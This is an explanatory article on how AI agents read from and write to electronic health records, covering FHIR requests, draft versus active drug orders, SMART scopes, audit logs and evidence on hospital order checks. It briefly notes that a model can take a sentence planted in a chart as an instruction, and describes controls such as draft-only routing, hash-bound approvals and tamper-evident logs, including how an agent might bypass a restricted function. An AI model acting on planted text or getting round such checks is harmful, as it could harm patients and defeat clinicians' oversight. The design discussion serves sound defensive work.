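# Read and Write Permissions for AI Agents in Electronic Health Records

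## What does it mean to read from or write to a health record?

An electronic health record is the system a hospital or clinic uses to store information about its patients and order their care. It holds each patient's identity, diagnoses (the "problem list"), allergies, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs such as blood pressure, and clinicians' notes. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on record tasks, contains 785,207 entries for just 100 Stanford patients, covering about five years. About 563,000 of these entries are laboratory results and vital signs, and about 22,000 are drug orders.

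Reading a health record means retrieving data without changing it. Writing to it means creating, changing or canceling anything in it, from a line in a note to a prescription. Some writes are orders, which are instructions for care such as a drug, a test, a referral to a specialist or a procedure. Pharmacists, laboratory staff and nurses work from these orders. Hospitals now have to decide whether an AI system connected to the record may write as well as read, and the decision depends largely on what happens to a write after the system makes it. The hospital rules described here are American, and other countries divide the work somewhat differently.

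### How an agent acts on the record

An agent is a language model that plans steps and calls software functions to carry out a task. Jiang and colleagues use pneumonia to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can describe the usual hospital treatment, while an agent can look up the patient's allergies, earlier cultures and other medicines, calculate risk scores, and queue antibiotic orders for a physician to review and sign.

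The model produces only text. A program around it sends it the task and a list of functions, with the details each function needs. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to fill in. The program turns that reply into a request to the health record and sends the response back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or reaches a limit. Jiang and colleagues gave their agents nine functions. Six search for patients, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drug orders and procedures, and three create entries for vital signs, drug orders and procedures. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a later Stanford test, set longer tasks that took an average of 27 function calls, with write functions for drug orders, tests, referrals, appointments and messages.

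The list of functions an agent can call works as a kind of permission. An agent with only the six searches cannot place an order, whatever text the model produces, though the record system should also enforce this limit through its own scopes and roles. Liu and colleagues stress that the agent never has the whole record in view and must gather information query by query, much as a clinician does. If it never searches for kidney function, it will write a potassium order without that information.

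### One read and one write

Outside software usually reaches the record through FHIR, a standard format and interface published by the standards organization HL7. FHIR sorts health data into types, such as Observation for a laboratory result and MedicationRequest for a drug order. Software uses ordinary web commands to read an entry (GET), create one (POST), replace one (PUT), change part of one (PATCH) or remove one (DELETE).

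Potassium makes a convenient example, because low levels are common in hospital and the usual remedy is simple. A read of a patient's potassium, stripped to its essentials, looks like this:

```
GET Observation?patient=123&code=2823-3

status:        final
test:          potassium, serum
patient:       123
value:         3.2 mmol/L
normal range:  3.5 to 5.5
```

The first line is the request, which reads the record without changing it, and the rest is the response. 2823-3 is the standard code for a serum potassium test. The layout follows HL7's *Example Observation*, which shows a normal value of 5.4. The 3.2 here is invented so that the patient needs treatment.

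One of the tasks that Jiang and colleagues set was to check a patient's latest potassium and, if it was low, to order a replacement: 10 milliequivalents (mEq, a measure of the amount of potassium) by mouth for every 0.1 below 3.5. This patient is 0.3 below, so the dose is 30 mEq. The write is:

```
POST MedicationRequest

status:      draft
intent:      order
medication:  potassium chloride, oral
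patient:     123
dosage:      30 mEq by mouth, once
requester:   Dr. Lee
```

HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, which describes the fourth release of FHIR, requires a medication order to have a status, an intent, a medication and a patient. The dose and the requester are optional, and the requester may be a device. The rules for American hospitals are stricter. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the conditions that hospitals must meet to receive Medicare payments, and its *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) requires every drug order to include a dose, a frequency, a route and the prescriber's name. An order can therefore be valid FHIR even though no pharmacist should fill it, and an order with every field completed can still have the wrong patient number.

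The first field, status, matters most. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2026), part of the draft sixth release, defines the status "draft" as "not yet 'actionable'", for instance because someone still needs to sign the request off. Changing the status to "active" turns the same message into an instruction to staff.

### From draft to dose

Nobody acts on the potassium order while it is a draft. The physician can edit it, delete it or leave it unsigned, and the patient gets no potassium from it unless the physician signs it.

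Once the physician signs the order, it goes ahead unless someone intervenes, whereas an unsigned order would have gone no further. The physician can still cancel it, and the pharmacist has the next chance to stop it. Under the CMS guidance, a pharmacist reviews every drug order before the first dose leaves the pharmacy, except in emergencies. The pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose, frequency and route suit the patient, whether the order duplicates another, and whether it conflicts with other medicines, laboratory results, diseases or recorded allergies. For the potassium order, the pharmacist might notice that the patient has failing kidneys, which clear potassium poorly, or takes another medicine that already raises potassium. The pharmacist then takes the concern to the prescriber, and the hospital documents the outcome.

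The pharmacy then dispenses the right quantity in the right form. Until the drug reaches the patient, the pharmacist, prescriber and nurse can each hold it back, and the patient can refuse it. At the bedside, the nurse confirms the five rights: right patient, medication, dose, route and time. Under the guidance, this includes checking for a documented allergy and for a prescribed dose that is itself unsafe. A nurse with doubts raises them with the prescriber. Once the patient has swallowed the potassium, nobody can take that dose back, and staff can only monitor the potassium level and stop any further doses.

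These people do catch mistakes. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from a US federal agency's patient-safety site, counts a wrong heparin dose as a medication error even when a pharmacist intercepts it before dispensing. But each of these people starts from the order. If the order is plausible but wrong, a nurse can confirm all five rights and still give the wrong treatment. CMS warns that prescribing errors can get through even when staff follow the five rights strictly. Outside hospital, fewer people are involved. A pharmacist still checks for interactions and allergies, but as PSNet notes, the patient or a relative gives the drug.

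### Kinds of write

Suppose the agent has picked up another patient's potassium result of 3.2, and this patient's is a healthy 4.4. If the physician only asked for the number, the physician can open the result, see 4.4 and discard the answer. If the agent wrote an order and somebody signed it, a pharmacist, a nurse and the patient each receive it as a physician's instruction. Other people rely on what the agent wrote, usually without knowing how it came about. A hurried physician can act on a wrong answer too, but that still takes a further decision by a person.

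How far the reliance spreads depends on the kind of write.

| Kind of write | Who relies on it | How staff put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Clinicians who later read the chart | Add to it or retract it |
| Problem or allergy list | Every later prescriber, pharmacist and nurse, and the software that checks orders | Mark the entry as disproved or entered in error |
| Message | The patient or colleague who reads it | Send another message and hope it arrives in time |
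| Test order | Whoever takes the sample or runs the test | Cancel it before the test happens |
| Drug order | Pharmacist, nurse, patient | Cancel it before the first dose, or stop it afterward |
| Cancellation | Staff, who now do nothing | Notice the gap and order again |

The risk of cancelling a drug order is easy to underrate because cancelling seems cautious. A cancelled order leaves the pharmacist nothing to dispense and the nurse no label to compare with a wristband, so a wrongly cancelled drug may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse. Jiang and colleagues gave their agents no function for cancelling orders.

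Adding to the allergy list also looks harmless, in this case because the effects are delayed. An agent summarizing a visit might read "mother allergic to penicillin" and record the allergy as the patient's. Two years later, the patient could arrive with a serious infection best treated with penicillin, and the prescriber would see the allergy and choose another drug. Even if the prescriber ordered penicillin, the pharmacist and then the nurse would check the same list and find the same false entry. They normally catch one another's mistakes, but they would miss this one because they all rely on the same source. The opposite error is worse. If the agent deletes a true allergy, the same checks find nothing and the patient could be given the drug.

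An allergy entry stays on the list until someone challenges it, which can take considerable work, whereas the potassium order ends when the nurse gives the dose. HL7 provides a "refuted" status for an allergy that clinicians have disproved with enough certainty, which may involve testing the patient or giving the drug again under observation. If someone can show that the entry was a mistake from the start, clinicians can mark it "entered in error" instead, but by then the person who could have shown this may have left.

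### How records handle mistakes

Staff normally preserve the original text when they fix a wrong entry, because others may have acted on it and the record is also a legal document. *Amendments in the Electronic Health Record Toolkit* (2012), from AHIMA, the professional association for people who manage medical records, describes several ways to change an entry after signature. An addendum adds information under its own date, time and signature. A correction changes what was inaccurate. A retraction hides a wrong entry from general view but keeps it in an earlier version, with a notice so that clinical staff can find it. Deletion removes the information permanently, and most health records do not allow it. In its Medicare guidance, *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), CMS similarly advises that the date and author of a change should be identifiable and the change itself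 permanently marked, although it treats this as best practice and not as grounds for refusing payment.

FHIR can support all this but does not guarantee it. When an agent updates an entry with PUT, the server creates a new current version, and a server that keeps histories can still return the old one. HL7 recommends keeping histories but does not require it, because many systems already in use don't keep them and would be hard to rebuild. A hospital would want to know whether its server keeps histories before it lets an agent change existing entries.

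Version numbers can also keep an agent from overwriting a newer change. For example, a nurse might correct a medication entry a minute after an agent reads it, and the agent might then save its own copy over the correction. To prevent this, the agent's software can send the number of the version it read along with its update, and the server rejects the update if a newer version exists. The standard allows servers to require that number but does not oblige them to.

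In HL7's status codes for orders, "on hold" pauses an order, "cancelled" withdraws it before any dose is given, and "stopped" ends it permanently partway through. "Entered in error" means that the order was never valid, and HL7 tells users not to mark such an order as "stopped". Someone who later read a mistaken potassium order marked "stopped" would conclude that the patient had needed potassium and had finished with it. Changing an order's status does not itself change what happens on the ward. Similarly, HL7 says that DELETE removes the entry by default but implies nothing about the real thing it described.

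The last difficulty is that a record may already have been copied elsewhere. AHIMA advises organizations to send an amendment to every place that received the original. Health information exchanges are networks through which separate providers share records. Diana Warner writes in AHIMA's journal that a correction has to reach the exchange as well, or other clinicians will keep treating the patient from the old version.

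### Reading has risks too

An agent that can only read health records is safer than one that can also write to them, but it can still cause harm. Each lookup exposes private information to the software that handles it, and the task may not require all of that information. An agent helping to replace a patient's potassium, for example, does not need their psychiatric history. The agent may also rely on chart text that is outdated, copied or wrong, and a language model can mistake a sentence planted in a document for an instruction.

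Misleading content does more damage when the same agent can write. Half of Jiang and colleagues' 300 tasks required a change to the record, often after a search. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes write tasks in which the model has to infer the details from the conversation so far. Its four-turn sessions start with a lookup and can end with a write, so if the model misreads a result in the first turn, it can enter the wrong dose in the fourth.

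## Who is allowed to write, and how does the record enforce it?

If an agent misreads a potassium result and places a wrong order, the order can harm a patient only if the record accepts it and staff treat it as genuine. Hospitals had this problem with people long before software, and they have built several layers of control to deal with it. Most of these controls can also apply to agents, but some work only because a licensed person is responsible for the order.

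### Authority to order

In the United States, a clinician's authority to order drugs and tests starts with a state licence. A physician's licence covers almost all of them. What a nurse practitioner or physician assistant may order, and how closely a physician must supervise them, depends on the state. The hospital then grants each clinician privileges, which set out what that person may do there. A dermatologist's licence may cover chemotherapy, but few hospitals would let a dermatologist order it. Licensing law was written for people, and how it applies to an AI agent is a separate question.

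The record enforces these permissions through roles. An administrator gives each account a role, such as attending physician, resident, ward nurse or scribe, and the role determines what the account can open and change. The role also determines whether the record releases a finished order to staff, holds it as a draft until someone else signs, or releases it and sends it to a supervisor to cosign.

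An electronic health record can hold an order until a second person signs it, or release the order immediately and collect the cosignature later. A medical student's order is typically held as a draft, while a resident's usually goes straight to the pharmacy. If a resident orders potassium and the nurse gives it before the supervisor cosigns, the cosignature shows that the supervisor accepts responsibility, but it cannot stop the dose. A promise that a physician will "sign off" on an agent's orders could describe either arrangement.

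### Orders that one person enters for another

Physicians do not have to type their own orders. The American Medical Association's *Is order entry a physician-only EHR task?* explains that nurses, medical assistants and even staff without credentials may enter orders under a physician's guidance, where state rules allow it. Medicare's incentive programs no longer require electronic order entry, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has dropped its ban on documentation assistants entering orders for physicians.

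Staff must not make medical decisions when entering orders, which the AMA says include choosing the order, its associated diagnosis and the reason for it. A trained scribe working beside the physician may enter any type of order because the physician has already made those choices. The scribe leaves every order pending until the physician reviews and signs it.

Staff may act more independently when a standing order has settled the choices in advance. The AMA's examples are vaccines, screening, routine tests for a known disease and on-the-spot tests. For a vaccine, a formal policy specifies the product, the order number and the diagnosis code, so the medical assistant has almost nothing to decide. The practice can then let staff sign the order without a cosignature, sign it with one, or leave it pending. The AMA excludes prescription drugs, expensive imaging, referrals and procedures from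 this arrangement.

Hospitals have two other arrangements, verbal orders and protocol orders. In a verbal order, a physician who is busy with a procedure tells a nurse what to give, and the nurse enters the order and reads it back. Under Medicare's conditions, hospitals must use verbal orders infrequently, and the physician or another practitioner responsible for the patient must authenticate them promptly. In a protocol order, the physician orders a set of rules once and the nurse applies them. Many hospitals replace potassium this way, using a fixed scale much like the one Jiang and colleagues gave their agents. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve such protocols beforehand.

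The AMA wrote its test for people, but it is also useful for software. An agent that fills in a vaccine order from a signed schedule does roughly what a medical assistant may already do. An agent that reads the chart, concludes that the patient needs potassium and picks a dose has made the medical decision itself. On the AMA's reasoning, it should at most prepare the order and wait for the physician's approval, as a scribe does. The agent's order is harder to check than a scribe's, however. A scribe writes down what the physician has just decided, so the physician can spot a discrepancy from memory. When an agent proposes an order, the physician may be thinking about it for the first time.

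### Controlled drugs and emergencies

The Drug Enforcement Administration requires anyone who signs an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, to prove their identity in two ways, such as a password plus a physical token or fingerprint. Staff may prepare the prescription, but the prescriber may not lend them the token or the password. The same restriction would seem to let an agent draft an oxycodone prescription but not sign it. The rule covers prescriptions that a pharmacy fills for the patient to take home, but not doses that nurses give on the ward.

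The security rules under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, require hospitals to have a way to reach patient data in an emergency. Many record systems have a "break the glass" function, which gives a clinician without the usual permission immediate access to a chart once they enter a reason. A privacy officer reviews the access later, and fear of losing their job over that review keeps most people from misusing the function. An agent can't be deterred this way, so a hospital would do better to have it pass the emergency to a person.

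### How outside software gets permission

People receive roles, while outside software usually receives scopes through SMART on FHIR, which adapts a common web method for giving an application limited access without the user's password. The hospital first registers the software. When the software starts, it requests scopes from the record's authorization server. The clinician logs in on the record's own page and approves the request, or the hospital has approved it in advance. The server then issues a token, a temporary credential tied to the granted scopes. The software attaches the token to every request, and the record should reject any request that the token does not cover.

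HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for American use, gives the format of a scope: whose access it is, the type of data, and letters for the permitted actions. The potassium agent might have these two:

```
user/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
user/MedicationRequest.c
```

The first scope lets the agent read and search laboratory results but not other observations. (A real scope spells out the category's full web address.) The second lets it create medication orders. The letters stand for the following permissions.

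| Letter | Action | What it would let the potassium agent do |
|---|---|---|
| c | Create | Enter a new potassium order |
| r | Read | Open an order it can already identify |
| u | Update | Change the dose or status of an existing order |
| d | Delete | Remove an order from the record |
| s | Search | Find all of the patient's current orders |

HL7 advises that software request only the permissions it needs, which is possible when each action has its own letter. HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0*, an older version, offered only "read" and "write". Medplum, a health record software company, treats "write" as create, update and delete together. Under the older scheme, an agent that only needed to add orders would therefore also get permission to change and delete them.

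### A clinician's login or the software's own account

The first word of a scope greatly affects how much damage a mistake can do. A "patient" scope confines the software to one patient. If the physician has Mr. Ortiz's chart open, the server supplies Mr. Ortiz's identity, and an agent that confuses him with another patient cannot write to the other chart. This does not protect against the physician having the wrong chart open. A "user" scope covers whatever the authorizing clinician can access. HL7's *SMART App Launch* lists the scope `user/*.cruds`, which lets software read and write everything the current user can access. For a hospital physician, this could mean thousands of patients.

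In both cases the software uses a clinician's login, and the clinician's role still limits what it can do. An agent working for a nurse should not be able to sign anything the nurse cannot. However, the older HL7 guide describes an optional permission that lets software renew its token after the user has gone offline, so an agent could write orders under a physician's authority while the physician is asleep. A hospital can withhold that permission.

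A "system" scope is for software that runs under its own account with no clinician logged in, such as a program that scans every ward for low potassium. HL7 describes such a service as working within the overall set of data that someone has configured it to access. The software's entries are easier to recognize because they carry the account's name. However, no clinician's role limits the account, so its configuration must do so, and the hospital must name a person who is responsible for what it writes.

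An agent can also avoid scopes by using a physician's password to operate the record's ordinary screens. This may be quick to set up, but the record cannot distinguish the agent from the physician, so it gives the agent every permission the physician's role allows.

### What certified records must offer

Even with a standard way of granting write permission, a record may have nothing for the software to write to. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the voluntary federal program that certifies American health records. Its criteria cover functions for a person at a screen, including electronic prescribing and order entry for drugs, laboratory tests and imaging. These functions also include checks for drug interactions and allergies during order entry, as ONC's *Criteria Updates Quick Reference* (2024) shows.

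For outside software, the requirement is much narrower. When ONC (2020) introduced its criterion for a standard FHIR interface, it limited the criterion to "read" services, so a record can meet it without accepting any orders from an outside agent. In October 2026, ONC cut 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), says that future requirements should "move beyond read-only interactions", but vendors do not yet have to act on this.

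Writing through the interface is therefore largely up to the vendor. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University design for controlling hospital agents, describes permission to place orders or send referrals as highly restricted and subject to contract negotiation. Some vendors offer it only through their own application platforms, each with a separate approval process. An agent that writes safely to one hospital's record may be unable to write to another's.

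### What scopes cannot limit

Suppose the vendor does allow it, and the potassium agent has permission to create medication orders. It now makes two attempts:

```
scope:  user/MedicationRequest.c

potassium chloride, oral,  20 mEq, once    within scope
potassium chloride, oral, 200 mEq, once    within scope
```

The first order is for an ordinary dose, while the second could stop the patient's heart. The scope covers both because scopes correspond to types of data, and both orders are the same type. The optional filter at the end of a scope does not solve this because it relies on FHIR's search fields. For medication orders, the standard fields include the drug, the patient and the status, but not the dose.

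Adding a dose limit to the scope would not be enough, because the safe dose can depend on a laboratory result that the scope does not take into account. Twenty milliequivalents can be right for one patient and dangerous for another whose kidneys are failing. The clinical limits have to come from elsewhere, such as the record's own order checks, a pharmacist, or a write check that tests the agent's proposal before it takes effect.

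The same gap affects drafts. Permission to create a medication order covers orders with the status "active" as well as "draft". Withholding the letter u stops the agent from activating an existing draft, but not from creating an active order. In principle, a filter on status could restrict the agent to drafts if the server supports such filters for writing, but a hospital should test this before relying on it.

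### Confining software to drafts

Wu and colleagues build the restriction into the order itself. In ClinGuard, the agent's proposal becomes a structured object that specifies both the order and where it goes. One of their examples, for a patient recovering from pneumonia, looks like this in simplified form:

```
kind:      order_draft
order:     physical therapy evaluation
priority:  routine
target:    OrdersComposer
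mode:      draft
```

The last two lines send the order as a draft to the screen where clinicians compose orders. High-risk orders stay drafts until an authorized clinician signs them.

ClinGuard does not let the agent write to the record, because a "draft" label would not restrain an agent that could change it. Instead, the agent sends its proposal to a separate program, which checks it against the hospital's rules. If the proposal passes, a connector with only the permissions needed for that action sends it on. The approval is tied to a hash, a short code computed from the action's exact contents. If the dose were changed after approval, the code would no longer match and the connector should not send the order.

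The restriction does not cover everything in the example. The orders, referral and message are drafts, while two tasks go to staff work queues and education leaflets go to the patient in "send" mode. The leaflets are harmless enough, but a hospital that believes its agent can only draft should check each kind of write, not just the orders.

Wu and colleagues have built the checking program and run it on past patients' data, but they have specified and not yet built the connection that would write to a commercial record. Hospitals can get much of the same protection more simply. The function that the agent calls can set every order to "draft" and offer no way to change that. The record can also give the agent's account a role like a scribe's, so that any order from it waits for a signature. This is better because it applies to every route that uses the account, whereas the agent might bypass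 a restricted function through another route into the record.

### How much an agent may see

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard limits how much patient information a hospital uses or shares for a given purpose, but it does not determine which writes are safe. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Minimum Necessary Requirement* says that a hospital's policies must identify which people or classes of people need access, what kinds of information they need, and under what conditions. For example, a billing clerk would normally see less of the chart than a nurse.

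The standard does not apply when a health care provider requests information to treat a patient, or when someone discloses it to the provider for that purpose. Hospitals may also give doctors and nurses the whole record as needed, if their policy explicitly says so and justifies it. A hospital could probably make a similar case for an agent that helps with treatment. If an outside company runs the model, the treatment exemption may not cover everything the hospital sends it, because such a company is normally a contractor and not a health care provider.

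It is safer to restrict the agent's access more than the law clearly requires, while leaving it the information it needs to order safely. The potassium agent needs potassium results, kidney function, current medicines and allergies.

HHS issued a revised Privacy Rule in November 2026. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and hospitals then have another 180 days to comply. Among other changes, it cuts the time they have to answer patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15.

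### Tracing a write

HIPAA's security rules require hospitals to give each user a unique identity and to record activity in systems that hold patient data. ONC's certification criteria also cover audit logs. ONC proposed dropping all 14 of its privacy and security criteria, partly because HIPAA already requires many of the same protections, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule kept them, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter.

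An ordinary log shows which account did what, to which patient and when. If the agent has borrowed Dr. Lee's login, this may not be enough, because Dr. Lee's name can appear on orders that Dr. Lee wrote, orders that the agent drafted and Dr. Lee approved, and orders that Dr. Lee never saw. FHIR has an entry type called Provenance with separate places for who acted and on whose behalf, and a hospital should fill in both. An adequate entry for the potassium order might look like this invented one:

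```
time:          02:14
patient:       123
action:        created order 88, potassium chloride 30 mEq, draft
software:      ward agent, version 3.1, account 417
on behalf of:  Dr. Lee
read first:    potassium 3.2 (taken 01:30), allergy list
signed:        Dr. Lee, 02:40, dose changed to 20 mEq
```

This entry shows an investigator that the agent never looked at kidney function, and that Dr. Lee signed 26 minutes later and changed the dose. The version number matters because the hospital may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. If the log kept only the signed order, it would list the dose of 20 under Dr. Lee's name and omit the agent's 30.

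Wu and colleagues specify a much fuller record. It includes what triggered the action, pointers to the data the system retrieved, the rules it applied and their versions, the alternatives it rejected, the required signatures and the outcome. It also keeps proposals the checking program refused, which a log of completed writes would miss. In their worked example, though, the entry for the required signature gives a role, "CaseManager", but no name. A hospital would also need the name to trace a write to a responsible person.

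The log must also be hard to alter, especially if the software can write to it. In ClinGuard, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain that follows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough access could still cut off the end of the log or replace the whole chain, so they require the hospital to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, who can later show whether entries are missing.

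## What checks an order before it reaches the patient, and do the checks work?

A scope that lets an agent order 20 milliequivalents of potassium also lets it order 200, so something else has to catch the larger dose. In an American hospital, an order passes through several checks. The order screen offers standard orders with the usual dose filled in. Software compares the dose with a limit and sometimes asks the physician to confirm who the patient is. A pharmacist then reviews the order, and a nurse scans barcodes at the bedside. Hospitals designed these checks for orders that people write, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

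### Replacing paper orders

Most of the automatic checks became possible only when hospitals replaced paper orders with order entry, in which clinicians write orders in the health record. Bates and colleagues (1998) studied this change at a large hospital in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*. On the same six units, the rate of serious medication errors that reached the patient, including those that could have caused an injury but did not, fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days.

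Most of that improvement came from errors that hurt nobody, which fell from 5.99 to 0.98. Preventable injuries fell only from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference that chance could easily explain. A later review, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled 16 studies that compared order entry with paper and found about half as many medication errors with order entry. Preventable injuries were also about half as common in the six studies that counted them. However, 13 of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after the switch, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The review also left out studies of children.

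Order entry is best at removing errors of form because it can require details such as a drug's frequency, but it can't determine whether the patient needs the drug. In *The impact of transition to a digital hospital on medication errors*, an expert panel judged possible errors in about 5,100 drug orders from before a hospital went digital and 3,700 from after. Procedural and administrative errors fell from 32.1% of orders to 1.3%, and dosing errors fell from 32.3% to 14%. Therapeutic errors were rare but did not fall (0.6% before and 0.7% after), and the share of orders linked to a severe adverse drug event stayed at 2.6%.

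Order entry also makes some errors more likely. For *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), Koppel and colleagues surveyed 261 junior doctors at a teaching hospital, interviewed staff and watched them work. They identified 22 ways the system raised the risk of a medication error. For example, doctors mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for dosing advice, and the system spread a patient's medicines over several displays, which made them hard to see together. Three quarters of the doctors reported seeing each kind of risk.

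According to American Medical News (2005), critics replied that the hospital's system dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied only one site. Koppel and colleagues also listed risks without counting injuries, so their work does not show whether the system did more harm than good.

### Two children's hospitals

*Unexpected increased mortality after implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared death rates among children transferred from other hospitals to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh before and after it introduced a commercial order entry system, which it did hospital-wide in six days. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). Adjusted for other factors, the odds of death were about three times as high after the change.

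Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced order entry from the same vendor, Cerner, in 2007. The hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reports that Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found a 20% drop in the death rate there over 18 months, or about 36 fewer deaths than expected. At Seattle Children's Hospital, which had made the change in 2003, the death rate held steady.

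Delay is the most likely explanation for the difference. Staff in Pittsburgh could previously write orders before a transferred child arrived, but the new system made them wait until the child was in the building, as Longhurst explained in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, described further delays in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Orders for a child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on one order, the physician could not add another, and nurses could no longer take urgent drugs from a nearby dispensing cabinet before someone entered the order.

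Stanford staff had read about Pittsburgh and spent 18 months preparing. They ran the new system alongside paper before it went live. Longhurst told Today's Hospitalist (*Finally, some good news about CPOE*, 2010) that they also kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for the first six months because they could not register the babies fast enough. After the system went live, urgent drugs reached patients 20% sooner than before.

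Neither study shows that order entry itself changed the death rate. The Pittsburgh study followed only transferred children over a few months. The Stanford study covered the whole hospital, which had also changed intensive care staffing and introduced emergency response teams at about the same time as order entry. Stanford saw no significant change in harm from medicines either, so its lower death rate is weak evidence about whether the error checks worked. But both results are consistent with the speed of an urgent order mattering a great deal. A hospital that adds checks to an agent's orders would have to watch for the same delays.

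### Order sets and defaults

An order set is a group of orders for a common situation that a clinician can open and sign together. A default is a value the system fills in beforehand, such as the usual dose. An order set for low potassium might include a default potassium dose of 20 mEq and a repeat blood test. This helps a physician who would have forgotten the test or left out the dosing frequency, but not one who hasn't noticed that the patient's kidneys are failing. It may even make the order look more carefully considered than it is.

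Defaults strongly influence what people order. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* reviewed eight studies of systems that suggested an opioid quantity, and in six of them clinicians prescribed lower doses. That is useful if the suggested amount is right. But in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, doctors and pharmacists at two hospital sites described prescribers accepting a suggested dose they had not intended. One physician estimated that 30% to 40% of pharmacists' messages concerned doses that differed from the standard one. The problem was worst on admission, when doctors record what the patient already takes at home, which may not be the usual dose.

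Stanford's children's hospital built 300 order sets, and Longhurst listed them among the possible reasons for its results. *Defining electronic-prescribing and infusion-related medication errors in paediatric intensive care* notes, however, that there is little data on whether order sets make ordering more accurate, and that some data suggest they increase duplicate orders.

### Dose limits and the Leapfrog test

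The simplest dose check compares a single dose with a maximum. It should catch an order for 200 mEq of oral potassium for any patient, but it will miss an unsafe order for 20 mEq for a patient with failing kidneys unless the software also reads the laboratory results. Software that checks orders in these ways and advises the clinician is called decision support.

Many American hospitals test their decision support each year with a simulation run by the Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety results. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. The hospital enters fictitious patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its own record system. A clinician then enters a list of dangerous drug orders and writes down how the system responds. Experts based almost all of these orders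 on real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger a warning or a block.

A hospital could score 100% by having its system warn about everything, so the test also includes harmless orders. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on the harmless orders or take more than six hours to complete the test.

Classen and colleagues analyzed results from 2,314 hospitals. They separated basic checks, such as those for allergies and single doses, from advanced checks that require more information from the chart, such as laboratory results, age or diagnosis.

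| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After a decade of work, the average hospital's system still gave no warning for about a third of the dangerous orders. The potassium order for failing kidneys falls under the advanced checks, where systems missed more than half of the dangerous orders. Real performance may be worse than these scores, because hospitals that volunteer for the test probably care more about safety than others do. The score also counts a warning as a success even if a physician could have dismissed it. Still, the score seems to measure something that matters to patients, since an earlier study cited by Classen and colleagues found four fewer preventable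 drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% rise in the score.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent scores average about 75% and that nearly 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Hospitals still score lower on advanced checks, including those for kidney function and for drugs that harm a fetus. The newer figure is not strictly comparable with the older ones, because Leapfrog has changed the scoring and dropped the allergy orders, which nearly every hospital's system caught.

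Co and colleagues also investigated why systems miss so much. Hospitals usually buy the rules behind their warnings from a separate company and then choose which warnings to switch on. With every warning on, one such product, Medi-Span, scored 94% in the researchers' test, while the 358 hospitals that used it averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019. The full product caught all the orders that were unsuitable for the patient's age, but the hospitals' systems caught only 22% of them in 2018. Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's owner, which has an interest in showing that the product is not at fault. However, Classen and colleagues had already found wide differences among hospitals using the same record vendor. The test of the full product left out the laboratory checks, so it doesn't show whether Medi-Span would catch the potassium order.

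Hospitals switch some warnings off because clinicians stop paying attention when they see too many. Stanford's children's hospital, for example, showed doctors warnings about doses but sent warnings about drug interactions only to pharmacists, because dosing errors do the most harm to children. Dose warnings do not always help, however. In another study of order entry for hospitalized children, summarized by AHRQ PSNet, dosing errors did not decrease despite features meant to prevent them.

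### Orders for the wrong patient

A dose check is unlikely to catch an ordinary dose of potassium ordered in the wrong patient's chart. Because the dose is normal, the order will trigger a warning only if it conflicts with something in that patient's record. One older safeguard makes such conflicts more likely by asking the clinician for a diagnosis that fits the drug. It prevented some wrong-patient orders in a study that AHRQ PSNet (2015) describes.

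Hospitals used to depend on staff to report these errors, and voluntary reports suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Jason Adelman and colleagues developed a measure that does not need anyone to report anything. It relies on what clinicians do when they notice the mistake themselves, which is to cancel the order and place it again for the right patient. A program searches the record's logs for that sequence, as in this invented example:

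```
10:02  Dr. Lee orders potassium 20 mEq for patient 123
10:05  Dr. Lee cancels that order
10:07  Dr. Lee orders potassium 20 mEq for patient 132
```

In what Adelman's group calls a "retract-and-reorder" event, the same clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the new order within 10 minutes of the cancellation.

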